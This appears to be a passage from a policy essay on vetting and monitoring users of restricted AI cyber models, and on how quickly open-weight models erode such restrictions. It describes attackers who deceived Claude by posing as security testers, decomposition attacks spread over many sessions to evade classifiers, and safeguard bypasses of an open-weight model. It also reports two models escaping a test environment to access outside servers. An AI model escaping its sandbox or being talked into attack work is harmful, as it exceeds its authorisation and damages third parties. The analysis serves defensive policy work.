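Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who posed as security staff to get Claude's help, telling it that it was working for a legitimate cybersecurity firm on defensive testing. They used Anthropic's Claude Code tool to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic was highly confident that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group.

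The attackers deceived a model that had little evidence except the conversation, so the case shows that an unsupported claim is weak evidence, but not how a formal check would have performed. The attackers might well have obtained a passport and a business registration, but they would have found it much harder to produce permission from 30 organisations that knew nothing about the test.

In April 2026, a small private group gained access to Mythos Preview, a restricted model, without going through Anthropic's selection process. The group began using it on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, which helped the group get in, according to Fortune (2026). The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access when the story came out two weeks later. Anthropic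 said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

So a provider also has to control access by its own staff and suppliers. Even if the check in the example had rejected every applicant who would misuse their access, it would not have stopped a group like this one.

Criminals can also take over the account of an approved customer. Google's security researchers warn that criminals are hijacking companies' access to AI models, sometimes running up more than $100,000 in charges in a day (Sugue, 2026, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*). Anthropic's threat report describes a political hacker who worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the secret codes that let a program use a model without a person logging in. Activity on a stolen key appears to come from the key's verified owner, which helps conceal the thief.

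These cases involved ordinary access rather than the restricted cyber tiers, but Anthropic also reports that some groups target trusted access programmes. One criminal, who had already stolen keys from an AI supplier, tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time.

### Protecting an approved account

Providers have tightened the rules on how approved users log in. An ordinary password is easy to steal through phishing, which means tricking people into giving away their login details, for example on a fake login page. A physical security key is phishing-resistant. It is a small device that holds a secret and uses it to prove to the real website that the user has the device. The FIDO Alliance describes it as something "no phishing email can steal".

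OpenAI now requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical key. It first set a deadline of 1 September, but its current help page lists 1 October for existing users. Users who don't comply return to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations follow a separate process, and GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from network addresses approved in advance.

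The keys are part of a wider set of protections. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) explains that these turn off passwords and account recovery by email or text message, since a thief who controls someone's email could otherwise take over the account. They also shorten login sessions and alert the user to each new login. But OpenAI's support staff can't restore access for honest users who lose their keys, and someone who loses every login method and recovery key may lose the account for good.

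Limiting how long an API key works also helps. Under Anthropic's current rules, Defense Access allows only keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December it will not allow API keys at all. An extortion group in Anthropic's threat report used one stolen key for about three weeks. A seven-day limit would have cut that time by at least two-thirds, unless the group was still inside the victim's systems and could steal the replacement key.

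These measures make the provider's original decision more useful, because the person using the account is more likely to be the one the provider checked. They don't stop an approved user from misusing the model or handing their device to someone else.

### Watching what users do

A provider learns much more about a user's intent once they start using the model, because it can see which systems they target and whether the work matches their application. It can review earlier requests only if it has kept them. Anthropic requires data retention in its cyber programme, with exemptions for some organisations, and OpenAI's Daybreak approval does not include "zero data retention".

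Keeping records also helps against decomposition attacks. In several weapons cases in Anthropic's threat report, users spread their work over many sessions to hide its purpose. A classifier that looks at one request at a time can miss this, but an investigator with the full record is more likely to notice it.

Retention has a drawback for honest users, since a security firm's requests may contain its clients' secrets. Anthropic is developing a system that would let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control.

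Misusers are rare, which is a problem for monitoring as it was for the original check. Suppose, to invent another figure, that an alarm wrongly flags 0.1 percent of honest accounts each month. With 95,000 honest users and one misuser, investigators would get 95 false alarms and at most one real one. They could probably review 96 accounts by hand, whereas they couldn't have interviewed 100,000 applicants. The original check makes monitoring easier by removing most of the misusers, and monitoring can use evidence that didn't exist when the user applied.

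If monitoring caught 80 percent of admitted misusers before they did any damage, each of the original 10 would have a 2 percent chance of getting past both checks. The chance that at least one would get past both would fall from 65 to 18 percent, which is still too high if the harm would be catastrophic. These figures also depend on the two checks failing independently, which is optimistic, because someone with a good enough cover story to fool a reviewer may also make their requests look like ordinary work.

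Providers do remove users. Anthropic's review of cyber misuse covered 832 accounts that the company had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards or investigators found them. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic took ten days to map the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. A ban can't recover what the model has already produced, so banning users quickly matters most where a single answer could do great damage.

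Banned users can also come back. Anthropic's threat report describes an operator who ran a service for life scientists in countries where Claude isn't available. The operator regained access within days of a ban and was soon using new accounts under different identities. Returning is harder when each new account requires a different passport and a matching face instead of just a new email address.

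Revocation can also affect honest users. OpenAI recently removed Daybreak Blue from some individual accounts after finding an error in its verification process. It apologised and asked those users to apply again, without guaranteeing approval. A provider has to be able to correct its mistakes quickly, but doing so could cut off an honest defender during an emergency.

### What verification is good for

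OpenAI tells applicants that it expects its checks, combined with its other safeguards, to reduce the risk of misuse substantially but not to prevent every case. That is a reasonable standard for most cybersecurity work, because a check can filter applicants effectively without proving what they intend to do.

If users must give their real names, an honest tester who already works under their own name loses a little time and privacy, while a criminal creates evidence that could help the police find them. Anthropic lists concealment among the main things criminals gain from stolen keys, which suggests that many of them care about hiding their identity. Some will steal access instead, but this takes effort and creates another chance of detection. State-backed attackers may have less to fear from foreign police and can probably get false documents more easily.

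Verification also makes approved customers answer for what happens on their accounts. Under OpenAI's terms, giving false information is a serious breach of contract. Customers must report any change in the information they gave, and most must cover OpenAI's costs if someone makes a claim over a prohibited use of their approved accounts. The usual limits on their liability don't apply. These terms give a large company a good reason to supervise its testers and protect its logins, but they do little to deter someone with few assets, for the reasons Shavell gave.

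Verification may benefit honest users most, because a provider can relax its safeguards for users it has checked. OpenAI quotes Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps, who says GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not solved after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI chose the testimonial, and some of the improvement came from a better model. But Atkinson also credits fewer unnecessary refusals, which OpenAI could hardly offer to anonymous users.

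Some early evidence suggests that restricted models are harder to misuse. In Anthropic's threat report for December 2025 to August 2026, the only case involving Mythos or Fable models was an attempt to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Verification can't fully explain this, because anybody can use Fable, which also has strong safeguards. The report would also omit any cases that Anthropic failed to detect.

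Anthropic goes further for biology, where it suggests that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced capabilities, because a classifier can't allow beneficial research and block harmful research when the requests look the same. This is a good argument against relying on a classifier alone. But the scientists in Anthropic's examples had real expertise and institutional affiliations, so a programme that only confirmed these facts could approve them. To provide protection, the programme would have to judge the institution and the project, and continue monitoring.

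OpenAI seems to rely less on individual identity checks as its models improve. Its Daybreak Blue tier reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but on GPT-6.2 Astra, Blue users get the standard safeguards and only the Red tier relaxes them. In August OpenAI described both tiers as open to individuals, but it now takes applications for Red only from organisations, although some individuals may have access as an exception.

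### When the user is honest and the model is not safe

Verifying a user doesn't show a provider how the model will behave. Even when an honest tester gives it a legitimate job, a model can attack a system that nobody authorised it to touch. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk "whether from misuse or misalignment". Misalignment means that a model pursues goals or takes actions that its developers and users didn't want.

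Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* reports that in July 2026, two of OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and accessed the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the tests itself, so no identity check on customers could have prevented the incident. OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved.

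An honest patient who is prescribed the right drug can still have a dangerous side effect. The clozapine programme dealt with that kind of risk by requiring blood tests, which had nothing to do with the patient's honesty. The AI equivalent is to limit what the model can do and monitor what it does. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to run security work in an isolated environment, specify which systems the model may touch and test the boundaries regularly. It also encourages them to use an automatic reviewer that can block risky actions before the model carries them out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra likewise describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, whether the user or the model causes them.

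## Generic drugs, open-weight models and the life of a restriction

If an AI provider denies someone access, they may find another model that does the same job, much as many OxyContin users switched to another opioid. The tiers in a drug plan, by contrast, depend on the availability of equivalent drugs.

### What a generic does for a formulary

While a drug is under patent, a plan has to pay something close to the patent holder's price or push patients towards a different drug. Once the patent expires, generic manufacturers can enter the market without repeating the original clinical trials. Several usually enter, and since their products are interchangeable, they compete mainly on price.

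Suppose a brand-name drug costs $300 a month and is in tier 2, where the patient pays the 2026 average of $36 and the plan pays $264. A generic then enters the market at $20 a month (both drug prices are invented). The plan puts it in tier 1, where the patient pays $12 and the plan pays $8, and moves the brand to tier 3. A patient who switches gets the same active ingredient and saves $24 a month, while the plan saves $256. A few patients may not tolerate one of the generic's inactive ingredients, but they can ask for an exception.

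An AI restriction, by contrast, works best if the misusers it turns away can find nothing nearly as good. An open-weight model with the same ability is like a generic that anyone can get without a prescription. With such a model available, the harm s that rejected misusers cause by other means rises towards h in the formula for substitution, d · N · (h − s). The restriction then prevents less and less harm, while honest users still have to fill out the forms.

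A patent expires on a date that anyone can look up, but an AI restriction stops working whenever another developer publishes the weights of an equivalent model. That developer can't take the weights back once people have copied them.

### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between closed and open-weight models as the time since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score.

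The research group Epoch AI combines results from several cybersecurity tests into one score. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4 from March, 162 for GPT-5.5 from April and 165 for Claude Mythos Preview, also from April. The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

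The gap in general ability looks smaller. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it with an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cybersecurity tests in the summer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only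 as far as a model almost seven months older. The simulation had no active defenders, and AISI treats this result as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer tests of this kind.

These figures differ partly because they were measured on different dates. The gap grows every day until the next open release, then drops. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, although the model hadn't changed. By the same reasoning, GLM-5.3 was only about five months behind when Z.ai published it in late August.

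The estimated gap also depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train a model towards a public test, on purpose or by accident, so the private figure may be more accurate. Open models also may not always be further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) matched GLM-5.2 to a closed model from December 2025 overall, but to one from February 2026 on cybersecurity.

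Raschka also compares open models only with closed models that the public can use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For a restricted capability, the relevant gap starts when the first approved defenders get the model, so it will often be longer than his figure.

In June 2026, Anthropic forecast that rivals would match its Mythos models within six to twelve months (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). By 29 September it had concluded that comparable models "have now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*). GLM-5.3 had come out less than three months after the forecast and less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It is not quite equal, since it still scores a little lower on Epoch's index.

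In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and so has a reason to publicise this, but AISI makes the more general point that anyone with a model's weights can often easily undo its training to refuse.

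### When an equivalent is already public

The security expert Alex Stamos criticised the government's action against Anthropic in June because he saw no added risk from Fable 5. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on the model and found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't already pose, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. By that reasoning, restricting Fable would hurt American companies without making anyone safer.

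Officials had grown worried after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model could find software flaws that hackers might use against critical networks. President Trump had also signed an executive order that month on vetting the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, though participation was voluntary for developers.

Stamos's reasoning is sound if the equivalents are real. A bypass of Fable's safeguards that gave attackers only what GLM-5.2 already offered would have added little risk. A bypass that gave them access to everything Mythos could do would have added a lot, because the best open-weight models in June matched closed models from before April, when AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability. The government hasn't published the evidence that would show which it faced. Its order also covered Mythos, but Stamos's finding was about Fable.

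Uren (2026) made a similar argument about Mythos itself on 26 June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. Given AISI's measurements, the argument was about two months early. GLM-5.3 made it much stronger in August, and two extra months are useful to a company repairing its software.

### How long a head start lasts

If equivalent models will arrive anyway, a restriction is best seen as a head start for defenders. It prevents some attacks while it lasts and gives defenders time to fix flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit later.

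Let L be the length of the head start and D the time from finding a flaw to getting the fix onto users' computers. Only the flaws that defenders find in the first

L − D

are fixed before attackers get an equivalent model. If L is six months and D is four, defenders have two useful months of searching. Cutting D to three months gives them half as much again, while a gap of only four months leaves them with none. A small change in either number can make a large difference to the value of the restriction.

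The software industry's convention for D, as Anthropic describes it, is that the finder publishes a flaw 90 days after discovering it or, if a patch is ready sooner, about 45 days after the patch. Glasswing's partners got Mythos Preview in early April and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in late August, so flaws the partners found by about the end of May had their full 90 days before GLM-5.3 came out.

Z.ai gave its security partners much less time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks and gave selected partners access in the meantime. Two weeks is enough to test the model's safeguards and perhaps fix a few urgent flaws, but most patches take longer.

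### What Glasswing found, and what got fixed

By early June, Glasswing's roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Many were probably real. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic manually checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical and confirmed 90.6 percent of them.

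The benefits also reached organisations outside the programme. Tolomia reports that large American banks with access shared what they learned with smaller banks without it. Anthropic at first required partners to keep their findings inside the programme, but later let them tell regulators, maintainers and the public if they disclosed the flaws responsibly. Partners have also used the model to write patches and to check new code before releasing it.

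No public count shows how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners have fixed, but Anthropic publishes figures for the flaws it reports to open-source projects. According to Openwall (2026), by 22 May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of patches for 97, or about 6 percent. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or 14 percent. These figures were early, and many maintainers had received the reports only recently.

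The later figures are worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record by early November, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

The 0.6 percent that comes from dividing 217 by 37,966 isn't Glasswing's success rate. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can see only the open-source part, so anything that Microsoft or Cisco quietly repairs in its own products is missing. The total also includes 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic withdrew. The 15 fixes in two months are harder to explain, unless Anthropic has been slow to record them. The security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained in June that Anthropic wasn't releasing enough detail for others to judge its results, and he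 called the data "fishy" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026).

AI has made finding software flaws much faster, but people still have to check the reports and write, test and release the fixes. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, according to VulnCheck. Better filtering can help. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

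A patch doesn't protect users until they install it, and it can show attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model produced working exploits for six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. The victim only had to load a web page. For an open-source project, D therefore has to include delivery, and faster updates may protect users more than another thousand bug reports.

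*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical flaws that autumn, which people called "Black October". The wave suggests that the head start ended well before defenders had finished their repairs, although a published flaw isn't an attack and some of the flaws must have come from defenders doing their job.

Glasswing was still better than releasing Mythos to everyone in April, which would have given defenders no head start. Its record suggests that a provider planning the next restriction should spend less on finding flaws and more on paying people to fix them.

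### Why a head start buys less in biology

In biology, D can easily be longer than L. Britain authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine backed by a full-scale trial about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. This was extraordinarily fast, and most people waited months more for a dose. With a head start of six months, L − D would be negative.

Defenders also have to know what they are defending against. A software company can find and fix flaws in its own code before anyone attacks, but vaccine researchers can't prepare in the same way for every pathogen someone might create. A vaccine against one pathogen may do nothing against another.

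Leicht expects that defenders might need "another few weeks" to resolve biological risks after the cyber ones. This seems far too optimistic for vaccines but is more plausible for defences that work against many threats, such as screening orders for biological materials, which he also recommends. Even these need suppliers in many countries to cooperate, which defenders can't secure by using a model.

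Open-weight models don't seem to be further behind closed models in biology than in cybersecurity. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 was a few months behind leading closed models in both areas. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. Doing well on such tasks doesn't mean a model can guide an amateur through laboratory work, so the practical gap may be wider.

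A restriction in biology is still valuable while it lasts, because the risk of disaster is lower when fewer people can get dangerous help. But when the head start ends, the world may be almost as vulnerable as when it began.

### Moving a capability down a tier

When a generic appears, a plan puts it in tier 1 and encourages patients to use it. There is a good argument that an AI provider should likewise loosen its restrictions on a capability once an open-weight model has it. By then the restrictions may prevent no harm, but they still keep some defenders from using the capability. Leicht describes a staged release that ends with everyone getting a model once it is no longer the state of the art. Anthropic, by contrast, requires its own safeguards to become stronger before it releases Mythos-class capabilities more widely.

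Keeping the restriction could favour attackers, because a criminal can use any model that works, while a hospital may have rules against using an unfamiliar Chinese model on its systems. Cost won't stop the criminal. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

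However, an open-weight model is rarely a perfect substitute. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so a user needs expensive hardware or a company willing to host it. That won't delay a professional gang for long, but it may deter a casual misuser who would type the same request into a chatbot. A provider can also monitor its own service and ban people, which nobody can do for a model running on a private computer. If every company loosened its rules to match the least careful release, one developer would effectively set the standard for all of them.

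A provider could avoid much of this problem by judging equivalence one task at a time, as regulators judge generics one drug at a time. When a generic version of one statin appears, a plan doesn't treat every other statin as a generic. GLM-5.3 can turn a published Firefox fix into an exploit, so work of that kind is a reasonable candidate for a lower tier. That success is weak evidence that it can attack a power grid's control system, so work on such attacks should stay in its current tier until someone has tested the open models on it.

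Anthropic could also release the capability to the public in stages. For example, it could first move a task from Red Team Access to Defense Access, which would open it to independent researchers but still require proof of identity. As the harm that a restriction can prevent gets smaller, only the lighter requirements remain worth the burden they place on honest users.

In biology, a provider should wait for better defences, as well as equivalent open models, before lifting a restriction. Suppose a misuser would cause an expected $1 billion of harm with a restricted model and $950 million with the best open one (the figures are invented). Although the models are nearly equivalent, refusing this person access still prevents $50 million of expected harm, ten times what each serious misuser caused in the earlier cybersecurity example.
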